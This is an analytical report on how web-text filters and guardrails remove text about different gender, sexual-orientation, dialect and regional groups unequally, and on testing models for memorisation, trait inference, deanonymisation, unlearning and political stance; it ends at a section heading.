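A filter may treat text about a group very differently from text by its members, so auditors need to measure both. For example, a sermon against homosexuality is about gay people, while a gay man's post about football is by a member of the group but not about it.

Dodge and colleagues measured whose text and which subjects a filter had removed from Google's C4 corpus. The corpus's builders had deleted every document that contained a word from a blocklist of "bad" words, such as "porn" and "sex". This reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the sampled documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

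Among the identity words, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. This was measured by pointwise mutual information, here the logarithm of the removal rate for documents containing the word divided by the rate for all documents. "Heterosexual" was among the most affected words, along with "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", so the blocklist seems to have removed discussion of sexuality in general. Dodge and colleagues then read a random sample of 50 deleted documents. Most were the kind of text the blocklist targets, but they judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating.

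Web pages rarely include the author's race, and Dodge and colleagues considered it unethical to guess. They compared dialects instead, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English.

These ratios are the largest in the published audits of text filters, but they call for some caution. Many Black Americans write in other varieties of English, and a model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages. The blocklist and the dialect model also both depend on vocabulary, so a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed could lead the model to label a text as African American English and the blocklist to delete it.

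In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) relied on what website authors write about themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted each author's interests, country and, for individuals, jobs or other roles. They then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site.

One English-language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the Eastern Asian pages were partly in another language, while others were in English but misclassified because they contained many product and place names. A page's topic often mattered more than its author's location, especially for the quality filters, one of which favoured game developers over home inspectors.

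Filters unrelated to religion can also change how much religious writing a corpus contains. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10 per cent of pages that another detector scored as most clearly English, 32 per cent of the pages by self-described Christians remained. These writers may use more ordinary prose than shopkeepers listing their stock, but the filter would still increase their share of the corpus.

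### How the choice of filter changes who loses text

Hong, Agnew and colleagues studied a filter based on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches its image. The filter keeps the best-matching 30 per cent of image-caption pairs. It kept captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" much less often than captions with other identity words, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive text. One possible reason is that the captions come from different kinds of website, some of which describe their images less accurately.

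The same audit found that filtering can widen an existing gap, an effect the researchers call "exclusion amplification". Among about 11,000 images with a single face, software labelled 42 per cent more as male than as female before filtering, and 64 per cent more afterwards. These labels are estimates, but Hong, Agnew and colleagues found the same pattern with a second method.

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven text filters on the same pages. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from an August 2024 Common Crawl archive. They matched the people named in the documents to Wikidata, a public database, and used it to sort them by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

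| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Slur list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The sexual word list, the one C4's builders used, removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The quality filters did the opposite. The stricter one favoured text resembling OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked and upvoted on Reddit, and removed 33.1 per cent of mentions of Western women and 44.6 per cent of mentions of Western men. The quality filters also affected the corpus more because they removed much more text. By calculation from the published figures, women accounted for 21.5 per cent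 of all mentions before filtering, 21.2 per cent after the sexual word list, and 24.7 per cent after the stricter quality filter.

Part of the gap in the sexual word list's removals exists because the list is designed to remove sexual text. Across the word lists and toxicity classifiers, the Western women whose mentions the filters removed most often were pornographic actors. Auditors therefore have to read the deleted text before calling a difference unfair, though the other removals may still be harmful.

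The comparison covers only people in Wikidata, who are mostly well known, so it includes hardly any private individuals, whom a privacy filter should protect most.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In the most detailed audit so far, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. They took sentences from Common Crawl and identified gender and regional origin using word lists and the Wikidata entries of people named in the text.

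The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged. The ratios are calculated from those percentages.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Ratio | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (slur list) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Shutterstock (sexual word list) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 1.6 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 1.3 |
| Dolma (toxicity classifier) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 0.9 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 1.1 |
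| HateBERT (abuse classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 | Too few | 0.1 | 0.2 | Too few |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 1.8 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 1.6 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 1.5 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 1.6 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 1.3 |

Four of the seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and the same four flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The slur list flagged mentions of transgender people less often because it contains few words used about them.

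Stranisci and colleagues describe calculating these figures on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not removal rates for the web. In the 2025 comparison, the same sexual word list removed between 1.6 and 4.2 per cent of mentions, not 48 or 77 per cent. The published rates also do not quite fit the description. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100 per cent, but those for cisgender mentions add up to 77 per cent.

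Selecting sentences this way can create a difference between groups that does not exist in the corpus. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people, and the sexual word list flags 20 of each. If the slur list flags 20 other sentences about cisgender people and none about transgender people, the selected set contains 20 sentences about transgender people and 40 about cisgender people. The sexual word list flagged all of the selected sentences about transgender people but only half of those about cisgender people, a ratio of 2, even though it flagged 2% of each group in the corpus.

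The guardrails were not used to choose the sample, so this problem affects them less directly. But their results partly matched those of the sexual word list (Cohen's kappa of 0.25 to 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the four systems do not provide independent confirmation. The direction of the finding is believable because it agrees with the older audits of text about LGBTQ people, but the size of the ratios is much less certain.

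In the regional figures, the sexual word list flagged 99.3 per cent of mentions of Central Americans, Qwen3Guard 98.7 per cent and Llama Guard 95.9 per cent. Llama Guard's rate for all other regions combined was 26.2 per cent. The Central American rates are probably this high because many of the sentences came from a few pornographic or escort sites that repeat similar text, and they are unlikely to reflect how the web as a whole mentions Central Americans.

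Stranisci and colleagues do not say how many Central American sentences they had, only that each region they analysed had at least 50. The slur list's rate of 0.2 per cent implies at least 400, but even that many would be weak evidence if they came from a handful of sites. The confidence intervals assume that each sentence is independent, so they would not account for this clustering. Counting the separate websites and reading a few dozen sentences would probably show whether it is present. Until someone does that, the figure should not be used as a measure of bias against Central Americans.

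Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. They often chose to keep text because it gave practical information (76 sentences) or a political view (54). In 16 cases they chose to keep it because it was first-person testimony, which is also the text a privacy filter is most likely to flag.

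The 500 sentences included extra cases where the systems disagreed, so these percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong. The students agreed on 85 per cent of sentences, but because both usually chose to keep the text, their kappa was only 0.46. Their answers are good evidence that the systems remove harmless text, but they don't reliably show how much.

The text that the filters left in is the most relevant to privacy. Llama Guard checked 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, and 34 per cent of its "unsafe" labels were for privacy. Llama Guard and the other guardrails each labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of these sentences unsafe, so Llama Guard's privacy labels applied to between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent of them. Nobody checked these labels by hand, and none of the filters was built to find private information. Still, a developer who relied on the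 filters for privacy would lose some harmless text about transgender people and leave most personal disclosures in the corpus.

### Why an accurate filter can still affect groups unequally

A filter for sensitive disclosures may be biased even if it makes no mistakes, because people tend to mention minority traits more often than majority ones. Newspapers write about "the gay mayor" but seldom about "the heterosexual mayor", so a filter that removes statements of sexual orientation will remove more text about gay people.

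Let *s* be the share of passages about a group's members that state the trait, *r* the filter's recall, and *f* the share of other passages that it wrongly flags. Then

removal rate = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

The ratio of two groups' removal rates, used alone, can make a less accurate filter look fairer. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 per cent of passages about named gay people mention their orientation, against 1 per cent of passages about named straight people. A perfect filter removes only those passages, so the ratio is 30. A filter that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other passages has a ratio of about 15. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent instead, the ratio drops to about 3, because it deletes much more harmless text about both groups.

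No published study appears to have measured *s* for these groups, but Lucy and colleagues offer some indirect support. They left race and gender out of their audit partly because people state them less often on "about" pages, and they warned that analyses based on self-description exclude people who omit such details.

The argument is strongest for sexual orientation, and it probably holds for health, since few people announce that they have no illness. It is less clear for religion. Christians are a majority in the United States, the websites' most common country of origin, yet "Christian" and "Catholic" were common enough self-descriptions for Lucy and colleagues to analyse. In politics, supporters of large parties declare themselves as readily as supporters of small ones.

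Implied disclosures are another source of bias. Annotators and language models may notice that "his husband" reveals a man's sexual orientation but overlook that "his wife" does too. A developer can test for this by changing "his husband" to "his wife" in flagged biographies and rerunning the filter. If the flags disappear, the filter is treating mentions of a husband, but not a wife, as disclosures of a man's orientation.

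A higher removal rate can also benefit a group. Removing gay people's names from a corpus protects those who could lose a job or a home if a model exposed them, but it also reduces what the corpus contains about gay people's lives. An auditor should report three rates for each group: how many real disclosures the filter removes, how much general text about the group it removes by mistake, and how much of the members' other writing it removes. The group may want the first rate to be high, but removing the other two kinds of text is nearly always a loss.

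### The nearest direct test of a privacy filter

No published audit appears to compare groups' removal rates under a filter for health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. The closest evidence comes from tests of tools that remove names from medical records. For *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), Xiao, Lim and colleagues replaced the names in 100 hospital notes with names from 16 sets and ran nine tools on the resulting 16,000 notes. Because each set of names went into the same notes, differences in recall came from the names, not the surrounding text.

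Most of the tools recognised some groups' names significantly better than others'. On average, they found rare names associated with White Americans more reliably than more common names associated with Asian Americans. They had particular trouble with names that are also ordinary English words, such as "An" and "Cleveland". The most accurate tool found 97 per cent of names overall and had one of the smallest racial gaps.

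These errors have the opposite effect to those of a blocklist. If a privacy filter looks for names first and misses an Asian American patient's name, the patient's diagnosis stays in the corpus. The group loses less text but also gets less protection, so a low removal rate may mean that the filter is missing the group's personal data.

Newer tools may have similar gaps. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that many name-recognition tools that don't use large language models are demographically biased. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that OpenAI's Privacy Filter may be more likely to miss names that are rare in its training data or follow unfamiliar conventions. They report its accuracy by language but not by demographic group.

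### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to remove text only when it discloses sensitive information about an identifiable person. This fits the purpose of a privacy filter and would spare the articles on medicine and same-sex marriage that C4's blocklist deleted. It requires a detector precise enough to distinguish disclosures from general text, and nobody has measured whether it narrows the gaps between groups. It would still treat groups unequally when writers leave majority traits unstated. For example, the filter could remove an article about "the gay mayor" but keep one about a straight mayor because it doesn't mention his orientation.

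It also relies on recognising people. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which concerns race-blind criminal charging, reports that OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6 per cent of cases, Presidio in 71.3 per cent, and a tool using GPT-5.4 in 22.8 per cent. The tools may still have caught most names, but one missed name may be enough to leave a disclosure in the corpus.

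Training on a wider range of names can reduce such errors and is the remedy with the best evidence. Xiao and colleagues retrained two tools on medical notes containing names from all 16 sets, then tested them on different names. Recall rose from 62 to 95 per cent in one tool, though its racial gap hardly changed. In the other, recall rose from 95 to 98 per cent and the racial gap fell by more than half. Retraining on only the most popular names widened the racial gap in both tools. The gender gap grew slightly even with the diverse names, so developers should measure every gap again after fixing one.

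Editing a blocklist is easier still. Ngo and colleagues removed identity words such as "Asian" and "Canadian" from theirs so that it would not delete text merely for mentioning a group, but they did not report how this changed removal rates by group. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web text at all.

A developer could also set different thresholds for different groups. Many classifiers give each text a score, and the filter removes texts that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose one threshold wrongly removes 2 per cent of general articles about Christianity and 6 per cent of those about Islam. Raising the threshold for text about Islam could lower the 6 per cent to 2, but the filter would then miss more disclosures about individual Muslims. None of the audits tested this approach. Aiming for equal overall removal rates would be worse. When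 one group's traits go unstated, there are fewer disclosures about that group to remove, so the developer could equalise the rates only by keeping the other group's disclosures or deleting harmless text.

Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting members of affected groups about how a corpus represents them. They also plan to recruit more diverse annotators, since two students cannot represent everyone whose text the filters remove. The builders of BLOOM, an open language model, did something similar when they worked with researchers' communities to choose websites for its corpus. But Stranisci and Hardmeier do not report whether this consultation changed any group's representation. Reviewers of a privacy filter could work mainly with general text and rewritten examples, so that the review does not expose real people's disclosures to more readers.

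Publishing removal rates would let outsiders check a developer's claims, but developers rarely do this. In a survey of 55 technical reports on language models and their data, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers did not release their filtering code, and that recent reports tended to describe their filters vaguely. They single out Dolma as an exception because its builders checked their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 only because they could recreate the corpus without the blocklist, and they published that version for others to study.

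Publishing a corpus both before and after privacy filtering would expose the personal disclosures the filter removed. The developer could instead publish the removal rate for each group, with uncertainty intervals and the number of documents behind each rate, and give independent auditors restricted access to a sample of the documents.

People rarely state majority traits such as being straight, so a filter that deletes every disclosure of sexual orientation will remove posts by gay people more often than posts by straight people, however accurate it is. The most promising remedy is to change what happens after the filter flags a text. The developer can rewrite the post to remove the details that identify its author, so that a gay man's account of coming out to his parents can stay in the corpus.

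## Testing what filtering changes in the trained model

Removal rates measure only what a filter does to a corpus. To find out whether filtering makes a model less likely to reveal someone's illness, or makes it treat people more fairly, a developer has to test a model trained on the filtered text, preferably alongside one trained on the unfiltered text.

### How researchers measure memorisation

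Tests of memorisation work because models usually predict text better if it was in their training data. Researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to a passage, check which of several possible details it rates most probable, or give it part of a passage and see whether it continues correctly. A correct answer is weak evidence of memorisation by itself, because a model may predict that Maria Keller was born in Germany from her surname alone.

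In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added extra passages to one corpus in each pair. The additions included biographies of invented people, with details such as nationality, birthplace, occupation and email address. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and used the ones that never appeared to measure how often a model could guess the details correctly.

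A model with eight billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, identified missing details with close to 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers supplied the rest of the biography. It did significantly worse when they supplied only the name. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens, so the effect depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the whole corpus. In smaller models, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had no measurable effect by the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to recover than ones spread throughout.

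*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) puts the *Olmo 3* pretraining data at about six trillion tokens. Sixteen copies per 100 billion tokens would be about 960 copies in a dataset of that size. The real threshold is probably lower for large models, because Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorise text from fewer copies.

Deduplication removes only copies that are worded alike. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies. The larger model could still supply the personal details, and when the biographies appeared many times, it supplied them from the name alone more accurately than a model trained on exact copies. If twenty newspapers each rewrite the story of a teenager at a queer event, deduplication may keep all twenty versions, and a model may learn the fact better from them than from twenty identical copies.

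A privacy filter can reduce this risk without being perfect. Suppose 50 differently worded pages give a man's HIV status, and a filter catches 90 per cent of such pages. If its errors are independent, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of removing all 50, but it will leave only about five. A model is less likely to memorise a fact from five pages than from 50. In practice the errors will not be independent, since a filter that fails to recognise the man's name may miss every page.

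Jiang and colleagues' company experiment also gives some direct evidence that removal works, since rewriting the training text kept the private facts out of the models' answers. Both that test and the one with biographies used ordinary details, so neither shows how readily models memorise diagnoses or religions. Wei and colleagues found that a model may memorise one fact from a document and not another, and that their tests give only a lower limit on what the model has memorised.

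### What an audit of a finished model can show

An outside auditor can rarely retrain a model with and without a particular text. The usual alternative is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a text was in its training data. This requires similar comparison texts that were certainly not in the data. Auditors have often used newer texts, but a model may find those harder to predict just because they mention recent events. When researchers removed such differences, most methods did no better than guessing.

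*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a fair way to test whether a model trained on a particular collection of data. Web text and code contain many random strings with a fixed format, such as shortened web addresses and the outputs of hash functions, which turn a file into a string of characters. An auditor can generate unlimited new strings of the same kind and have the model rank the real string among them. If the model has never seen the real string, every rank should be equally likely. If real strings tend to rank near the top, the model probably trained on the collection they came from.

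The team took 100 real strings from each collection and generated 127 alternatives for each string. The test identified the training data in all 31 cases, across three Pythia models and one OLMo model. It gave no false positives in seven cases where the collection had not been used for training.

The method works because it pools weak evidence. For the largest Pythia model, the best measures scored a real training string above an invented one about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is far too unreliable to establish whether a developer used an individual's post. A negative result does not show that the collection was left out.

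This audit also cannot confirm that a privacy filter worked, because it measures the leakage of random strings rather than sensitive disclosures. If a developer removed every diagnosis from a medical forum but left the random strings in place, the test would still show that the model had trained on the forum. A model might also reproduce a hash without reproducing any patient's name. The audit can help establish where training data came from, which matters for a developer's legal duties.

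Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, present a newer method that combines evidence from different parts of each document to list the documents a model probably trained on. If the method's assumptions hold, the auditor can limit the expected share of wrong entries to a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. One of their case studies uses a collection of 112,165 health questions and answers.

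The auditor needs the probability that the model assigns to each token, similar documents that were certainly not used in training, and a small set of documents for which it is already known whether they were used. A regulator could demand these from a developer, but "quietheron" could not easily obtain them to check whether one forum post was used.

Testing a model is much easier with access to its training data, because an auditor can search the data for whatever the model produces. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* notes that this data is unavailable for most models, even those that anyone can download. Indexing a large corpus for search is also slow. The index of the *Olmo 3* pretraining data took 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours to build and takes up 52 terabytes.

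### When removing one person's data exposes another's

Removing some personal data can make a model reveal other personal data that it did not reveal before. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) showed this with email addresses in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset. The dataset was encyclopaedia text into which they had inserted real addresses from the energy company Enron's public email archive, each only once.

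Researchers gave a fine-tuned model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced. They then deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the first one had not. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of deletion, and other prompts might have revealed more. Deleting a random 10 per cent of the addresses also exposed new ones.

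Training involves some randomness, so Borkar and colleagues also trained five models without deleting anything. The models trained after deletion revealed more new addresses than any of those five. The first model could already predict the newly exposed addresses fairly easily. It seems to have been close to memorising them, and once the most easily memorised addresses were removed, the new models memorised the next easiest ones.

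In a second experiment, the team trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10 per cent to all of them. The model trained on half the addresses revealed 57, while the one trained on all of them revealed 283. Adding addresses also increased the number revealed from the first tenth by as much as 7.5 times.

The two results are compatible. Deleting a few addresses can expose their neighbours, but halving the number of addresses cut the total revealed by 80 per cent. This favours filtering thoroughly before training over removing people's data one person at a time as they complain. It is also a reason to test the retrained model for everyone's data, not just that of the person who asked for removal.

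Later training can also expose data from earlier training. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that became recoverable only after a model trained on text containing similar names. When they repeated the training without that text, all but 10 of the addresses stayed hidden. A developer who tests only the pretrained model may miss a disclosure that appears after fine-tuning.

These experiments used small datasets, in which one email address is a much larger share of the text than it would be in a web corpus. Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses, but they expect their results to extend to other sensitive information. Diagnoses have no standard format, so they may affect one another less than email addresses do.

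### Inferring traits that nobody stated

A filter can only remove what is in the corpus, but attribute inference often uses text that someone gives the model later. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first broad study of this in *Beyond Memorization*. They gave nine models comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight traits of each writer, including age, location, occupation and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

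Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found only a few common quotations and web addresses. The models were using general knowledge, such as which city has hook turns. No privacy filter would remove that knowledge, and few people would want one to. Removing identifiers from the comments did not prevent the inferences, because the remaining words still contained the clues. *Beyond PII* (2025) likewise finds that text-cleaning tools help with explicit disclosures but are not very effective against implied ones.

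The eight traits did not include health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, but later work has covered politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to decide whether American forum users were Republicans or Democrats. On Reddit, using only posts outside political forums, GPT-4o achieved an F1 score of 0.61 from a user's posts in a single community, and 0.80 when its most confident guesses were combined across communities. Random guessing would score 0.5. Results remained strong after the researchers removed posts that a classifier judged to be political.

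Some subjects reveal a writer's party more than others. On a debating site where users had stated their party, the model scored 0.75 from arguments about politics, 0.74 from arguments about religion and 0.69 from arguments about health. Sport and music revealed less. The model chose between two parties, and the Reddit users were active in partisan communities, so undecided people would probably be harder to classify. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that a model could also infer party preference from the advertisements people saw, with 42 per cent accuracy, well above its baselines.

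A political inference about an anonymous account is far more serious if someone can identify the account's owner. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities. The researchers first removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67 per cent), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

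People who link their accounts to their real names probably take less care to stay anonymous than someone like "quietheron", so the 67 per cent is probably too high for most pseudonymous accounts. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent gave names for 11 of 33 participants, and the researchers judged nine to be correct, though they could not fully verify this. A corpus with masked names could be vulnerable in the same way.

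Memorisation may have helped the agent identify the forum users, since Hacker News is probably in most training corpora. But in the team's related experiments, performance improved when models spent longer reasoning, which suggests that memory was not the main factor. The agent could also search the web, so removing the dentist's post from a training corpus would not prevent this kind of identification while the post was still online.

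A third kind of test checks what a model associates with a person's name. For *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), Staufer and Morehouse built a tool that lets people check this for themselves and ran studies with EU residents. In a related paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (2026), Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues report that GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 features of everyday people with at least 60 per cent accuracy. Some of those predictions may be guesses from the name or from what is common in the population, and filtering could prevent only those that come from training pages about the person.

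Inference from training data alone seems to be harder. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs into the training data, with each author's character description kept hidden. Their models did little better than chance at choosing the right description for a username from ten candidates, though their best accuracy at matching a description to a username was 34 per cent. The greater risk is that a user gives a capable model the text to analyse. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers concentrate too much on memorisation, and counts only 5.8 per cent of published work on language model privacy as addressing this kind of inference.

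### Deleting someone's data after training

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Dana Whitlock is gay, and Dana asks the developer to delete that information. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, argues that a developer must first establish which facts about a person the model has memorised. Removing the newspaper story's influence might help if the model learned about Dana from it, but there may be nothing specific to remove if the model inferred the answer from a user's prompt that mentioned the Queer Youth Ball. The developer could test this by asking the same question about an invented teenager with a similar history.

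The fastest response is to block the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes training the model to refuse requests for personal information and monitoring attempts to obtain it. A developer can add an output filter within hours, apply it to every version of a model and remove it if it causes problems. But the information remains in the parameters, so the filter doesn't protect anyone if others can download the model and run it without the filter. A filter based on Dana's name would also block answers about anyone who shares it, and it would miss descriptions that don't name her, such as "the girl who took tickets at the ball".

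Output filters have the same difficulty as corpus filters in recognising a disclosure. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tested language models as privacy checkers for summaries of people's chats and found that they missed even serious leaks, including disclosures of diseases. More powerful checkers were not much better. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block attempts to identify people, because each request looks like ordinary searching or summarising.

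Retraining without the person's data is the most reliable way to remove its influence. Borkar and colleagues call it the current gold standard and used it in their deletion experiments. Retraining a large model for each request is too expensive to be practical, so a developer would normally collect requests and apply them to the next model. The people who asked would remain exposed until then, and removing their data could expose others. Retraining also removes only the copies that the developer finds, so the new model could learn the same thing about Dana from a reworded story on another site.

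Unlearning adjusts the existing model to try to avoid that cost, so a developer needs separate evidence that the data's influence has gone. A model that no longer repeats the newspaper's sentence may still answer a question about Dana in other words, just as Wei and colleagues' models recalled details from reworded biographies. Wei and colleagues offer their invented biographies as a test for unlearning, because researchers know exactly how often each one appeared and can check whether a method has removed one without damaging the others.

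Borkar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which unlearning made membership inference more accurate, including for people whose data had not been removed. A developer who uses unlearning should therefore test whether the model still reveals the deleted fact when asked in different ways, whether it reveals anything new about other people, and whether it still answers unrelated questions as well as before.

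Continuing to train a model on other text may also make it forget personal data. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the model forgot biographies that appeared only early in training. But Borkar and colleagues found that forgotten email addresses sometimes returned when later text overlapped with them. Forgetting is a useful extra protection, but a developer cannot promise that it will last.

### What toxicity filters did to models

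Li and colleagues hoped that better filtering would make models less biased as well as more private. The early experiments mostly tested toxicity filters, not privacy filters. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) summarises three of them. Longpre and colleagues (2023) found that toxicity filtering made models less likely to generate toxic text, but also worse at recognising toxicity and at generalising to other tasks. Xu and colleagues (2021) and Welbl and colleagues (2021) found that detoxifying training data marginalised minority groups, affecting both their dialects and text that mentions them.

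Both results probably occur because a filter removes more than its target. A model needs examples of insults to recognise them, and it learns less about gay people if a filter removes much of the harmless text that mentions them. A privacy filter could have a similar effect if it deleted general text about illness or religion along with personal disclosures.

Masking is less likely to remove useful content, but it may not remove bias. The developers of CommonPool blurred the faces in its images. Hong and colleagues report that models trained on the blurred images performed about as well as models trained on the originals and could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. Either the blurring missed some faces or the models used other clues, such as clothes and surroundings. Similarly, a text model could learn stereotypes about Muslims or disabled people from stories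 even if a filter had masked every name.

### Political text and the models' political stances

The idea that changing a corpus will change a model's opinions assumes that the opinions come from the corpus. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues looked for that connection in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, since revised). They drew random samples from four pretraining corpora, excluding code and mathematics, and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

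They then compared the stances of corpora and models on eight policy issues, such as migration, the environment and social welfare. For each issue, the corpus's stance is

(*S* − *O*) ÷ (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of documents supporting the policy and *O* the number opposing it. The result ranges from −1 to 1. To measure the models' stances, the researchers asked them to respond to 239 statements from European voting guides, with 2,160 answers per statement to allow for differences in wording and random variation.

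| Pretraining corpus and model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio (95% interval) | Correlation with the model's stances (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73 to 1.82) | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, later stage) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59 to 1.73) | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17 to 2.38) | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
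| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45 to 2.66) | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |

Every corpus has more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with ratios from 1.66 to 2.55. The intervals cover only sampling error. On a set of news articles, the labelling method found 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. However, most documents in the two validation sets were political, while about 95 per cent of web documents are not, so the validation gives little evidence of how often the method labels an ordinary page as political. A separate count based on the known leanings of news sites also found more left-leaning documents in three of the corpora.

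A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between a model's stances and its corpus's, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The average was 0.84 across the four pretraining comparisons in the table, and 0.88 when three comparisons with the data used in later training are included. The result for Pythia was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

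These correlations are high, but Ceron and colleagues describe them as associative, not causal, so they do not show what would happen if a developer removed some of the text. Each correlation is calculated from only eight issues, so the intervals are wide. Models and corpora may also agree because both reflect opinions common in English writing generally.

The corpora are also too similar to show whether a model's stances come from its own training data. The stances in different corpora correlate at 0.96 on average. If a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with those in its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another developer's, the model must correlate at 0.77 or more with the other corpus, despite never training on it. A better test would use corpora that differ substantially in their politics.

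Correlation also does not measure the overall strength of the stances. If a filter halved every stance in a corpus, the correlation with a given model would stay the same. Correlation therefore cannot predict whether training on the filtered corpus would weaken a model's stances, or change the model at all.

A privacy filter would leave most of this text alone, because an article in favour of higher taxes usually discloses nobody's politics except perhaps its author's. But a crude filter that deleted general text about sexuality or religion could affect one side more, since Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents focused more on the rights of LGBTQ people and right-leaning ones more on Christianity. The shift in the corpus might be small. If a filter removed 10 per cent of the left-leaning documents in Dolma 3 and 5 per cent of the right-leaning ones, the ratio of left-leaning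 to right-leaning documents would fall only from 1.77 to 1.68.

Later training could easily outweigh such a change. The datasets used to teach OLMo 3 to follow instructions and match human preferences contained less political text, but their left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 and 4.5 to 1, respectively. A developer who wants to know how a privacy filter affects political bias should therefore test the model before and after these stages.

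### Comparing models with and without a privacy filter

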